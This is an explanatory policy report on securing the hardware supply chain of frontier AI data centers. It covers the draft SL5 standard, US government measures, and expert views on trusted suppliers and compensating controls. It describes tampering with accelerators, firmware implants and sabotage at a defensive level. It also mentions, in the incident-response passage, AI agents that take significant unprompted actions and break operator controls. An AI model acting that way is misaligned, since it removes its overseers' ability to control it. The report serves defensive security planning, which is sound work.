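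The rack then goes into a Red Zone, a physically hardened area with no wireless devices and generally no windows. The draft bases these areas on the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. At least two people with the highest clearance level must be present at all times. The vendor's technicians can help install the rack, but someone with that clearance must escort them continuously, and the operator must log what they do. This rule appears looser than RAND's SL4, which bars all third parties from the protected setup.

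At first startup, each accelerator checks its firmware and produces a signed record of the result. The accelerators then authenticate one another and encrypt the links between them. The developer should load the weights only after these steps.

After installation, the developer must inspect critical hardware periodically and assess changes and updates, including new firmware, before making them. Failed parts will also need replacing, and NIST's guide recommends a plan for buying spares and clear rules on when second-hand components are acceptable. This advice belongs to SA-4, one of the controls for which the draft doesn't tell operators to apply the guide. A developer would be wise to follow it anyway, since a rushed order for replacements could bypass much of the earlier vetting.

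### Unresolved questions and government help

In an appendix, Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether accelerators that meet their requirements will be available in time. Without those accelerators, developers can't carry out much of the draft. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether the defenses against harmful sequences of operations are feasible for ordinary work such as training, fine-tuning and running models. An accelerator that accepted only preapproved sequences might suit a finished model but would be awkward for researchers who change their code every day.

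Other questions concern how much shielding the racks need, whether each Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how to screen people who aren't US citizens or who work in foreign offices. The screening question affects suppliers as well as AI developers, because accelerators and their parts come from companies in many countries. The appendix lists two questions under "Supply Chain Security", but both are about screening the data that AI models take in, not how an operator could verify what happened at a foundry.

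The draft Security Level 5 standard says government help may be needed in three areas that affect hardware, one of which is chip manufacturing. The Defense Department's Trusted Foundry program could help with some components, but private companies can't use it unless they are working for the government. The draft doesn't specify which components, or whether they include AI accelerators.

The draft also requires devices that encrypt traffic between facilities to meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for encryption equipment that private companies can buy. Governments and their contractors can also get equipment that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard. The draft says this might be preferable, and it lists as an open question whether the commercial standard is strong enough against the attackers it considers.

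The draft Security Level 5 standard is most direct about government involvement when it discusses personnel screening, where it calls private vetting "inherently limited". Government involvement could take the form of classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. The limits of private vetting matter for trusted supply because the draft also requires screening for suppliers' engineers.

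RAND looked to the national security community for its supplier list, but under NIST's guide, organizations can draw up their own lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers. A developer that does this can start without waiting for a government agency, but it won't have the intelligence services' knowledge of suppliers.

Thiergart and colleagues updated the draft on June 4, 2026, but kept the version number 0.1. They say they developed it with AI labs and government partners, and they invite feedback. NIST, by contrast, ran a formal comment period on Guo and Tomlinson's data center draft until September 25, 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. No lab, chip vendor or government agency appears to have published comments on the Security Level 5 draft, so it is hard to tell whether chip makers consider its requirements achievable or would agree to them.

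No later version of the standard appears to be public. MATS reports that the team is now building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with AI labs. These could help answer some practical questions, such as how long inspections take and how much the required checks slow research.

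## What the US government has asked for since the 2025 AI Action Plan

The SL5 Task Force thinks AI developers may need government help with chip manufacturing and with screening suppliers' staff. The White House had already set out what the federal government wanted in *America's AI Action Plan*, released on July 23, 2025. The plan recommends actions for federal agencies. It doesn't bind private companies, and agencies need contracts, regulations or new laws to carry out much of it.

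In the AI Action Plan, the White House calls for high-security data centers that are protected against the strongest state attackers, but that part of the plan doesn't mention suppliers. The request for American hardware is in the part on construction permits, which doesn't set a level of security. The plan doesn't require the most secure data centers to buy from trusted suppliers.

### High-security data centers for military and intelligence use

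The White House expects agencies to use AI with some of the government's most sensitive data, because AI is already good at processing raw intelligence. It therefore wants the data centers that run this AI to be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", who roughly match RAND's OC5 attackers. The White House says the data centers "must" be resistant, which is a firmer standard than RAND's SL5, but it doesn't say how to test this.

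This part of the White House plan concerns data centers where agencies deploy models and give them secret information, whereas RAND and the SL5 Task Force started from the theft or sabotage of the models themselves. A few pages of an intelligence report are much smaller than a model's weights, so an implant could leak them through a much narrower channel. Limits on outgoing data that protect weights well might do little to protect documents, which would make trustworthy hardware more important.

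One of the plan's two recommendations on these data centers is to create "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers", a passage highlighted in the American National Standards Institute's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House wants the Defense Department, the intelligence community, the National Security Council and NIST, including NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to lead this work with industry and, where appropriate, federally funded research centers. RAND runs several of these centers, so its security levels could easily end up in the standards.

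Breaking Defense, a trade publication, interpreted the plan as putting the Defense Department in charge, though the White House lists all four bodies as leaders. Which body leads could affect who can use the resulting standard. The Defense Department can write requirements into its contracts and classify the details. NIST normally publishes its work, and private companies can adopt it voluntarily. A public standard would be more useful to a private AI laboratory, but a classified one could name distrusted suppliers without revealing how the government learned about them.

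CAISI has no obvious background in hardware supply chains. According to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026), it began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and tests the most advanced American and foreign AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and made it the industry's main government contact for AI testing. Judging whether foreign spies have infiltrated a circuit-board factory is a job for the intelligence agencies.

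The other recommendation is that agencies make more use of "classified compute environments", meaning computer systems approved for secret information. Agencies can do this under existing approval rules, without waiting for the new standards. But if they buy a lot of hardware in the meantime, whoever writes the standards will have to decide whether servers already in use must meet the new supplier rules.

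### American products and adversary technology

In the section on permits, the White House wants agencies to speed up environmental reviews and offer federal land for data centers, but says builders must not use "adversarial technology that could undermine U.S. AI dominance". It recommends that the "domestic AI computing stack" consist of American products, and that supporting infrastructure such as energy and telecommunications be free of information and communications technology from foreign adversaries.

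The test for computing hardware is stricter but harder to interpret. Nvidia is an American company, but its accelerators use chips from a Taiwanese foundry and, often, Korean memory. They count as American if the test goes by the designer's nationality, but probably not if it goes by the place of manufacture. The White House says elsewhere in the plan that chip manufacturing must return to US soil, so it evidently knew that many American chips are made abroad and probably meant hardware from American companies. If so, the test would not address tampering at a foreign foundry.

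The test for energy and telecommunications excludes only adversaries, so a Korean transformer would pass. Korean memory, however, might fail a strict version of the American-products test. Neither test would exclude an American or allied company that a foreign intelligence service had infiltrated.

The government already had some powers to restrict foreign suppliers. Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act bars federal agencies from buying certain Chinese telecommunications and video equipment, including Huawei's, and from contracting with companies that use it in important systems. Under Commerce Department rules, the department can also block or restrict transactions in information and communications technology from foreign adversaries.

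| Question | High-security data centers | AI infrastructure in general |
|---|---|---|
| Which components? | The plan leaves this to the new standards | The computing stack, plus software and "relevant hardware" in supporting infrastructure |
| Which suppliers? | No test | American products for computing; no foreign-adversary technology in supporting infrastructure |
| Who pays? | No answer | No answer |
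| Does it apply to private laboratories? | Probably only to those that run models for military or intelligence agencies | Apparently yes, but with no specific means of enforcement |

The unanswered question about private laboratories matters most for the proposals by RAND and the SL5 Task Force. A company could train the world's most capable model in its own data center and fall outside the plan's high-security provisions, because the data center holds no government secrets. Under the heading "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", the White House also wants agencies to work with AI developers on threats such as hackers and insiders, but that section doesn't set a security standard for the companies.

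Who pays for vetted hardware affects what a standard can require. A government customer could cover the extra cost for a few sites of its own. If private laboratories had to pay for it in all their data centers, they would have a strong reason to argue for a narrower standard.

### The Biden order that came before the plan

President Biden had tried a different approach in January 2025, when he ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to lease federal sites to companies that would build large AI data centers at their own expense. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, as a response to the data centers' growing energy demand.

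The leases gave the government a way to impose conditions. Companies on these sites would have had to follow standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, and to buy an "appropriate share" of their advanced chips from US factories. The Action Plan leaves open who would pay for such requirements and whether they would apply to private laboratories. Under the leases, the developers would have paid, and the rules would have applied to private laboratories that leased the land but not to those building on private land.

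The domestic-chip condition would not have protected well against tampering. A company could have bought some of its chips from US factories and the rest elsewhere, and a single altered accelerator may be enough for an attacker. Requiring a share of domestic chips makes more sense as a way to give new US factories customers, which might make trusted hardware easier to find later. The supply-chain security standards could have addressed implants more directly, but they would have needed to define a trustworthy supplier.

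President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he released the Action Plan. He did this through his own order on data center permits, one of three he signed that day, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump kept the idea of using federal land but dropped Biden's requirement to buy American-made chips for those sites.

### Section 1513 and the Pentagon's contractors

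Congress went further than the Action Plan in the fiscal year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, which was enacted on December 18, 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems that the department acquires. The secretary must then change the department's procurement rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework. In *CMMC for AI*, Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, called the law "an important first".

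The framework must cover risks to the supply chains of AI systems, including counterfeit parts, as well as adversarial tampering, theft and insider threats. Counterfeit parts are hardware, so the Pentagon can't address only software. But Congress didn't mention accelerators, foundries, firmware or countries of origin. The secretary could satisfy this part of the law with inspections and supplier paperwork, or go as far as creating a list of approved manufacturers.

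Congress defines the covered technology as an AI system acquired by the department, together with "all associated components" used to develop and deploy it. It gives source code, model weights, methods, data and evaluation software as examples. The list isn't exhaustive, but it includes no hardware. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that an accelerator is an associated component, and a contractor could respond that Congress would have mentioned chips if it wanted to regulate them.

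The law applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems under an agreement with the department. It covers a cloud company that runs a model for the Pentagon, but not a chip designer that only sells accelerators to that cloud company. The Pentagon would have to impose requirements on the chip designer through the cloud company's purchasing terms. An AI laboratory that does no business with the department isn't covered, however valuable its models are.

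If a laboratory sells to the Pentagon, Section 1513 could cover more than the systems the department uses. Suppose the laboratory trains a model for the public in its own data center and later supplies the same model to the department. The weights would then be part of a covered system, and the contractor's duties can extend to development as well as hosting, so the Pentagon might claim authority over the site where the laboratory trained the model. Applying the rules only to a separate copy on government systems would be easier, but a thief could then target the original.

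Congress told the secretary to give priority to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest the strongest attackers. For these, the strictest tier must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", a legal category covering systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. The Pentagon can therefore work from existing rules. RAND starts from what an attacker can do, which better shows whether the defenses are sufficient but gives procurement officers fewer existing rules to use.

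The instruction to reuse existing standards may work against this aim. As far as feasible, the secretary must draw on NIST's SP 800 series and build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' cybersecurity. IFP also recommends adapting CMMC and NIST standards for advanced AI infrastructure, but warns that they don't fully protect against the most sophisticated attackers. It wants the government to help data centers directly in areas such as supply-chain security. Congress also says that extra requirements for the toughest tier should, where feasible, suit all of the department's software systems, which makes it awkward to include detailed requirements for AI chips.

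Any strict supplier rule would also have to pass a cost-benefit test. The secretary must weigh the harm of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks, and must tailor requirements narrowly to each contractor's work. A rule that delayed a Pentagon system for two years while a chip designer added security features might fail this test, but one that excluded a few suspect makers of network equipment would be much more likely to pass.

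Congress set no deadline for finishing the framework. It required only a status update to the congressional defense committees within 180 days, by June 16, 2026, and didn't require the Pentagon to publish the update. Section 1513 provides no money, but the framework must include a timetable and identify resources and funding mechanisms, so the Pentagon will eventually have to address who pays.

Other sections of the same law cover related subjects. The table is based on the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

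| Section | What Congress ordered | What it means for hardware suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A security policy for all AI systems used within the Defense Department | The policy must address counterfeit parts |
| 1531 | Attention to energy and usage needs when planning data centers on military installations | No supplier test |
| 1532 | A ban on Defense Department use of AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and certain countries, including China and Russia | The ban concerns AI systems rather than the hardware they run on |
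| 6603 | Policies on using publicly available AI models in classified environments | The policies concern the testing of models |

In Section 1532, Congress excluded suppliers by company and country, and allowed the secretary to grant waivers case by case. It could have written a similar rule for the servers and accelerators in military AI data centers, but in Section 1513 it left those decisions to the Pentagon.

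### The NSA's duty to issue guidance

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), Congress required the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop and publish guidance on defending AI technologies against theft by hostile states. The guidance must also cover sabotage, although the main instruction mentions only theft.

The guidance must identify the parts of the AI supply chain where an adversary with access could compromise an AI system. Data center operators need similar information before choosing suppliers. For example, the NSA might conclude that server management controllers are a more likely target than accelerators, and operators could then focus their vetting on those controllers.

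The NSA could include the short list of trusted providers that RAND wanted, but Congress doesn't require one. Naming acceptable companies would be awkward for an intelligence agency, since leaving a company out could look like an accusation. The NSA could more easily share a description of the weak points in the supply chain, but buyers would still have to judge companies themselves.

Congress set no deadline for the NSA to issue the guidance. The NSA may issue it at classified or unclassified levels and decides which agencies, researchers and companies should receive it. A laboratory without cleared staff might never see the most useful version. The guidance isn't binding by itself, but it could become binding on contractors if the Pentagon required them to follow it under Section 1513.

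### What agencies had done by December 2026

News searches on December 4, 2026, found no published standard of the kind the White House called for in the Action Plan. One may still exist, because the press could have missed a draft or the responsible agencies could have classified one. It is also unclear whether the NSA has issued its guidance under Section 6601.

The closest public document is Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST, but it does not cover the supply chain, so operators cannot use it to learn which hardware suppliers the government considers trustworthy.

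NIST and the NSA have moved faster on incident response for AI agents. In October they joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. The practices cover agents that take significant actions without being told to and break the operator's rules or controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST presented them as progress on the Action Plan's recommendations for incident response.

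These practices don't tell operators which hardware to buy. The definition used by NIST, NSA and CISA also excludes actions that an "adversarial source" directed the agent to take. If a foreign state used a hardware implant to instruct an agent, the incident would therefore seem to fall outside that definition, though some of the advice on monitoring and shutdown would still be useful.

On September 29, Trump told agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA has a Super Intelligence Security Center. A future data center standard may therefore not have "artificial intelligence" in its title.

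The administration has otherwise relied mostly on voluntary arrangements with AI companies. Trump's order of June 2, 2026, created a voluntary framework for the most advanced models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. According to Crowell & Moring, they committed to monitor models, check internal controls and allow outside evaluation. A company could keep these commitments without inspecting the hardware that runs its models.

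A presidential memo in June came closer to addressing the security of private laboratories. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that Trump directed agencies to protect frontier models, and the data centers that power them, from foreign adversaries. Private companies own most such models, so the memo appears to cover facilities that the Action Plan's high-security provisions leave out. But it assigns the work to agencies, which might be able to share warnings with a company but not to make it replace a supplier.

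Work on federal land has gone ahead separately. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. In October the Air Force invited companies to lease land at five bases. The government could put supplier rules into the leases, as Biden had planned, and would have more bargaining power with these tenants than with a company that owns its land.

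Federal rules on the equipment around the servers have become more specific. In October 2026, WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to data center developers, warned that an executive order on bulk-power equipment could affect their projects. The order excludes local distribution facilities, and whether it covers other equipment depends on the equipment's type, its foreign connections and Energy Department decisions. A developer could therefore face federal restrictions on a foreign transformer but have no comparable AI data center standard for deciding which accelerators to trust.

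WilmerHale advises developers to find out, before they buy power, cooling, control, security and network systems, where each product and its firmware were designed, made, programmed and serviced, and who ultimately controls the vendor. It also recommends contracts that require bills of materials and preserve the buyer's right to replace a supplier. This legal advice is more detailed than anything on suppliers in the Action Plan, but developers don't have to follow it.

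Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (November 30, 2026) that Washington must stop treating the security of leading AI laboratories as "a private business decision". Laboratories without government contracts still largely choose their own hardware suppliers, subject to general trade and security restrictions.

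## The main views on holding AI developers to trusted supply

People who work on AI security disagree about whether AI laboratories should remain free to choose their own suppliers. Some want the government to start replacing suspect suppliers immediately, while others want it to arrange trusted sources that laboratories could use later. Skeptics expect laboratories to refuse any strict requirement. Others would design data centers to stay secure even if some of the hardware is compromised.

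### Secure the supply chain now

Harris and Harris (2025) make the most urgent case in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report for Gladstone AI, a company that studies the national security risks of AI. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, laboratory researchers and data center executives, to learn what a US government project to build superintelligence (AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks) would need. They conclude that the country must fix its hardware supply chain whether or not it starts such a project.

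Advocates of acting now point to lead times. Moving production of key components to the United States or its allies would take years. Designing a chip also takes years, and nobody can add security features to the hardware afterwards. If the government waits for political consensus on protecting the most advanced AI, they argue, the data centers will already be full of suspect parts by the time it acts.

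Harris and Harris's main example is the baseboard management controller, a small computer that administrators use to control a server. They report that ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70% of the world's chips for these controllers and that its chips are in every Nvidia DGX server. They expect that Chinese intelligence already targets ASPEED, but they offer no public evidence that anyone has compromised its products. A rule that excluded only Chinese companies would still allow ASPEED's chips.

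Harris and Harris want a simple American replacement for current controller chips that outsiders can easily audit. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could fund its development, and the government could guarantee purchases to give a manufacturer a reason to build it. In the meantime, they would make suppliers disclose where their controller chips come from and require more than one source, including for firmware. Replacing these chips is a much smaller job than replacing the makers of AI accelerators, and it may be the most practical of their hardware proposals.

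Harris and Harris also want the United States to make as many of its own transformers, power supplies, cables, network devices and cooling parts as possible, because they worry about shortages as well as tampering. China is investing heavily in its own AI infrastructure, so they expect Chinese manufacturers to supply Chinese projects first and American buyers to face growing delays. American factories would help with both problems, whereas inspecting Chinese parts would help only with tampering.

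Harris and Harris don't think inspection is enough against a state that controls large parts of the supply chain. They say their sources described sabotage techniques too sensitive to publish. One former intelligence official told them the only guaranteed defense is to control everything from mining the minerals to installing the finished component. No AI developer could meet that standard, and Harris and Harris accept that a real project would have to trade some security for speed.

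One objection is that the plan takes too long to protect the data centers that matter most. Harris and Harris think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, about as long as they expect reshoring to take. They could answer that this is a reason to start immediately, and that the new factories would still be useful if AI progressed more slowly. But a developer building a data center today needs some other protection in the meantime.

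Making hardware in the United States also does not guarantee that it is free of tampering. Intelligence experts told Harris and Harris that adversaries already carry out a significant amount of low-grade sabotage on US soil. Harris and Harris argue that Taiwanese supply chains are easier to disrupt and harder to protect. That is plausible, but moving a factory to the United States would then only reduce the risk.

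A saboteur may also have cheaper options than an implant. Harris and Harris describe a physical attack, costing $20,000 to $30,000, that could disable a $2 billion data center for at least six months. They say cheap additions to the building could block some versions of it. A security chief with a limited budget might reasonably buy those before paying extra for American cables.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strong the case is, because most of the interviewees are anonymous and many of the technical passages are redacted, including a possible workaround for parts that the United States can't make soon. There may be good reasons for this secrecy, but readers have to accept the most alarming claims about hardware largely without being able to check them.

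### Prepare now and decide later

In his 2025 proposal for IFP, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo worries about lead times, as Harris and Harris do. He thinks the United States would be years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, even if national security suddenly depended on it. But he wants the government to aim for "optionality", which means developing the tools to reach SL5 quickly without committing to use all of them. Agencies could apply the tools to systems they receive from AI companies, or the companies could apply them themselves. The government could later require this, pay for it or leave it voluntary.

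This approach avoids a difficult argument about how dangerous AI will become. A policymaker who doubts that any AI system will need SL5 might still pay for a supplier survey, just as a city may plan for a flood it doesn't expect. Nevo also argues that optionality doesn't in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to install a slower or more expensive system until they have a reason to.

He gives two reasons why companies won't do this work on their own initiative. The first is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than whoever causes it. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in an AI system to use in a war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so the company has too little reason to pay for protection, even if it takes ordinary theft seriously.

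His other reason is that a laboratory that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. A rule covering every American laboratory would remove most of this disadvantage within the country, but not against Chinese competitors. Government funding would also reduce the disadvantage, and wouldn't need a rule.

On hardware, Nevo would first have the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security trace AI components from manufacture through deployment and identify parts that have only one source or that come from adversary countries. The bureau would also list alternative suppliers with their prices and performance, and look for places along shipping routes where someone could tamper with a delivery. Nobody can sensibly choose trusted suppliers without most of this information, and a single company would struggle to collect it.

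The government would then consider several measures based on what the map showed:

- whitelists of trusted suppliers that meet strict security standards
- a national program to oversee foreign components
- investment in domestic production of the most critical parts
- reserves of critical components, on the model of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve.

Nevo leaves the details open. He doesn't say who would run the whitelist or whether a company could appeal against being left off it.

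A reserve would suit some components better than others. An accelerator stored for three years may be well behind the latest model by the time someone needs it. Power equipment and server controllers change more slowly, so stockpiling them would probably make more sense. Parts would also have to be vetted before they went into the reserve, because storage would not remove anything an attacker had put into them.

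Nevo also wants the government to share some of its anti-tamper technology with chip designers, which it has been reluctant to do because the technology is sensitive. CISA or CAISI would run test sites where specialists try to break into AI hardware. If this worked, commercial accelerators might gain protections that buyers could check, and the choice of supplier would matter somewhat less.

Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites, then full-scale SL5 data centers. The pilots would run finished models but not train large new ones. Engineers could use them to test security technology, and they could also house a model in an emergency if it turned out after training to be strategically important. The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with private partners, much as it does with the Energy Department's national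 laboratories.

If the government owned the data centers, it would choose the hardware and could refuse to buy from any supplier it distrusted. This would not protect models that remained in private data centers, so the plan depends on laboratories agreeing to move their most sensitive models or on the government requiring them to.

The SL5 Task Force is pursuing the same idea from the private side. It aims to let a laboratory implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. In her 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart suggested that governments reward early investment, for example by giving more secure companies access to cheaper power or exempting them from some building regulations. Both would appeal to a company that is short of electricity and in a hurry to build, and they would cost the government less than paying for the hardware.

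The weakness of optionality is that some options are open only to people who commit early. For example, the draft Security Level 5 standard calls for security features in accelerators that the chip designer may leave out if only a few customers ask for them in time. Keeping a hardware option open therefore means committing to a large part of it in advance.

It's also unclear who would use the option. The externalities and competition that keep companies from preparing would remain once the tools were ready. Nevo's proposal allows for a later mandate, but the government would have to impose it during a race, when delays are most unwelcome.

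### Expect laboratories to refuse

Some security practitioners think that strict supplier rules are necessary against top state attackers but that AI companies will never follow them. They argue this mostly in informal discussions, based on experience with high-assurance systems in other fields. In their account, a client asks for a level of protection, and the specialist explains the only way to get it. The client refuses because of the cost, then installs something much weaker and calls it equivalent.

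A laboratory might replace an audit of an accelerator's firmware with a questionnaire for the manufacturer, or declare its existing hardware vendors reliable. RAND's summary table and the draft Security Level 5 standard give buyers enough discretion that a company could claim compliance without changing any suppliers.

Interviews by Harris and Harris lend this view some support. A former cyber operative told them that current clusters of AI hardware were "not even close" to SL5 and that companies had money, "but not for this". A former OpenAI researcher, who stressed that he was guessing, thought the company's leaders expected little punishment for poor security but feared losing the race to build advanced AI. These are individual opinions from early 2025 or before, and they show at most that some informed people were pessimistic.

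The practitioners had predicted that network isolation alone would make companies reject SL5. More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), which sets out the company's public security goals. In May 2026, the company said that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

But Anthropic kept working on the idea. By October it had built a prototype that ran some of its workloads in isolated conditions, mainly to measure how much productivity would be lost. It planned to deploy systems that run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future", and had started using other controls from the project. This is the best available reply to the claim that no laboratory will accept such inconvenience.

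The practitioners could point to what the prototype left out. The original plan, preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), included physical security to match the isolated network, but the company put most of its effort into the computing side and prioritized other work over the physical controls. Its public account of the project doesn't mention hardware suppliers. Because the prototype was an experiment, these omissions don't mean Anthropic would refuse to include the same measures in a real data center. Whether it adds the more expensive parts later will be a better test.

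Another reply is that customers and governments can penalize refusal. According to Harris and Harris, data center builders mostly follow the security requirements in their customers' contracts rather than any common set of best practices. A large customer, such as the Pentagon or a major laboratory, could therefore write supplier rules into its contracts and get at least some builders to follow them. Someone would still have to check whether the builders followed the rules in substance.

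If the practitioners are right, the effort might be better directed at limiting the damage after a theft. Some of them prefer this but have little hope for it, since a company would first have to admit that its defenses will probably fail. This approach would also do less about sabotage, because a government can prepare for a rival that has stolen a model but can't easily make up for months in which its own models underperformed unnoticed.

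### Assume that some hardware is hostile

Thiergart is trying to make SL5 achievable, but she doesn't expect developers to replace their whole supply chain. She said in *Security* that "we don't have time to onshore the supply chain", and that developers would instead need compensating controls, which are protections that make up for the lack of others. For example, a developer that can't be sure of its network cards might encrypt everything that passes through them.

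This approach lets a laboratory build sooner than it could if it waited for trusted factories. The laboratory can keep buying the best accelerators available and put its effort into restricting what they can reach. It also doesn't need to know which supplier an attacker has infiltrated.

Thiergart would also make the systems much simpler. Each component gives an attacker another way in, so a developer that removes half of its network equipment has fewer suppliers to worry about and fewer devices to monitor. This could make it more realistic to buy the remaining equipment from a short list of trusted suppliers.

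Even Harris and Harris partly accept this approach. They warn that the United States shouldn't base its strategy on the assumption that China has failed to infiltrate TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most AI chips. In a footnote, they suggest that "trustless" computing schemes may make some components safe to use even after certain kinds of tampering, and they want secure computing to be a top national security priority. This is in slight tension with their official's claim that only full control of the supply chain is guaranteed to work, but a partial defense may be more useful if a complete one can't be ready in time.

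Anthropic has built a prototype for "inference verification", which checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. The company designed it to guard against attackers who might modify a model after training. It might also expose some hardware tampering, because an implant that altered a model's answers could cause the check to fail, but it wouldn't catch an implant that copied the weights without changing the outputs. Anthropic reports that a related measure, signing its internal traffic, has already caught one rare and harmless fault.

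The main objection is that the protections also run on hardware, so the developer still needs some trusted suppliers. But it needs fewer of them, and the devices that run the protections can be simpler than an accelerator. This would be an improvement if a small amount of trusted equipment could contain a large amount of untrusted equipment.

Containment also does little against an implant that only makes accelerators fail early. The operator could keep spares from a different supplier and compare results between machines, but this would be expensive for a large training run.

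### What developers have promised

Anthropic has published the most specific plan on hardware purchasing, but it dates from October 2024 and doesn't mention servers or accelerators. The plan was among the protections Anthropic intended to introduce under ASL-3, the third level of its own safety scale, which is separate from RAND's. Anthropic planned to buy employees' devices directly from vetted manufacturers and to keep a list of approved hardware and peripherals. Its policy page still records the plan, which it called non-binding (Anthropic, 2026).

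The ASL-3 security standard of that period also aimed more broadly to allow only trusted code and hardware in model development. That aim could have covered accelerators, but it came with no public test of which suppliers to trust. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state from its scope. The change concerned people rather than hardware, but it suggests the standard wasn't meant to stop the most capable state operations.

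Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, that some more dangerous systems would likely need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". These include systems that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons and systems that could automate AI research. RAND requires hardware audits at SL4, so a company that followed the recommendation fully would have to address the security of its accelerators. But Anthropic presents SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone.

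The reason is the competition problem that Nevo described. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some of its former commitments make sense only if other companies match them. It has made separate commitments that apply when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. A supplier rule that bound every leading laboratory could therefore achieve more than it required, because it would also remove Anthropic's stated reason for holding back.

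In October 2026 Anthropic added data center physical security and platform security to a set of improvements it hopes to mostly finish by July 2027. It said these areas matter more now that it is building its own data centers and running more software directly on the underlying machines. A company doing this chooses more of its own hardware, so supplier rules would affect it more. Platform security could well include firmware, but the public summary doesn't mention suppliers, and Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap.

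OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets new AI laws in California and the European Union. The protections it lists include encryption of unreleased weights, approval by several people for access, staff screening, and access controls and inspections where it hosts the weights. OpenAI doesn't say whether the inspectors look for altered hardware. The list contains no rule on hardware sourcing, but OpenAI describes it as incomplete. The company is also certified to ISO 27001, a general information security standard that covers supplier relationships, so it presumably reviews its vendors to some extent.

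OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework, not this framework, remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. Nevo complained in 2025 that the Preparedness Framework didn't commit the company to any concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. His criticism may no longer apply, because OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

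Nevo was also unimpressed by Google DeepMind. He reported that it planned only SL2, which requires no hardware audit, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind may have strengthened its plan since then, and what it and Meta now promise about hardware suppliers is unclear. Google designs some of its own accelerators, which gives it more influence over their security than most laboratories have.

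None of these promises would require a developer to replace an untrusted accelerator supplier. They are also less ambitious than they may look, because most laboratories were still far from high security. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most of the leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, and added that some were much lower.

Around the same time, an AI security expert told Harris and Harris that the next generation of models might already need SL4, and that reaching it would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". A laboratory that started in April 2025 might therefore have finished between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. Anthropic was still treating SL4 as a recommendation in July 2026, so it probably hadn't spent the previous year rushing to meet every part of it. Its isolated prototype suggests progress beyond Thiergart's estimate in at least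 one area, but a company can be good at isolating its systems and still know little about who made its servers.

### Three factual questions

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much delay is acceptable for the sake of security. But much of it is about facts, starting with how likely someone is to tamper with the hardware. Harris and Harris believe that China is already trying to. If they are right, each new data center full of unvetted equipment adds to the danger, so delaying the requirements is risky. But if hardware attacks are very rare compared with hacking and bribery, a developer would do better to spend its money on software and staff.

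The effect of a supplier rule also depends on how soon enough trusted hardware would be available, which Nevo's map of the supply chain would help to estimate. If enough vetted accelerators could be ready within two years, a government could impose the rule without stopping AI development, and the practitioners' prediction of refusal would look less certain. If they would take ten years, a strict rule would amount to a ban on large SL5 data centers, and laboratories would have good reason to look for a weaker substitute.

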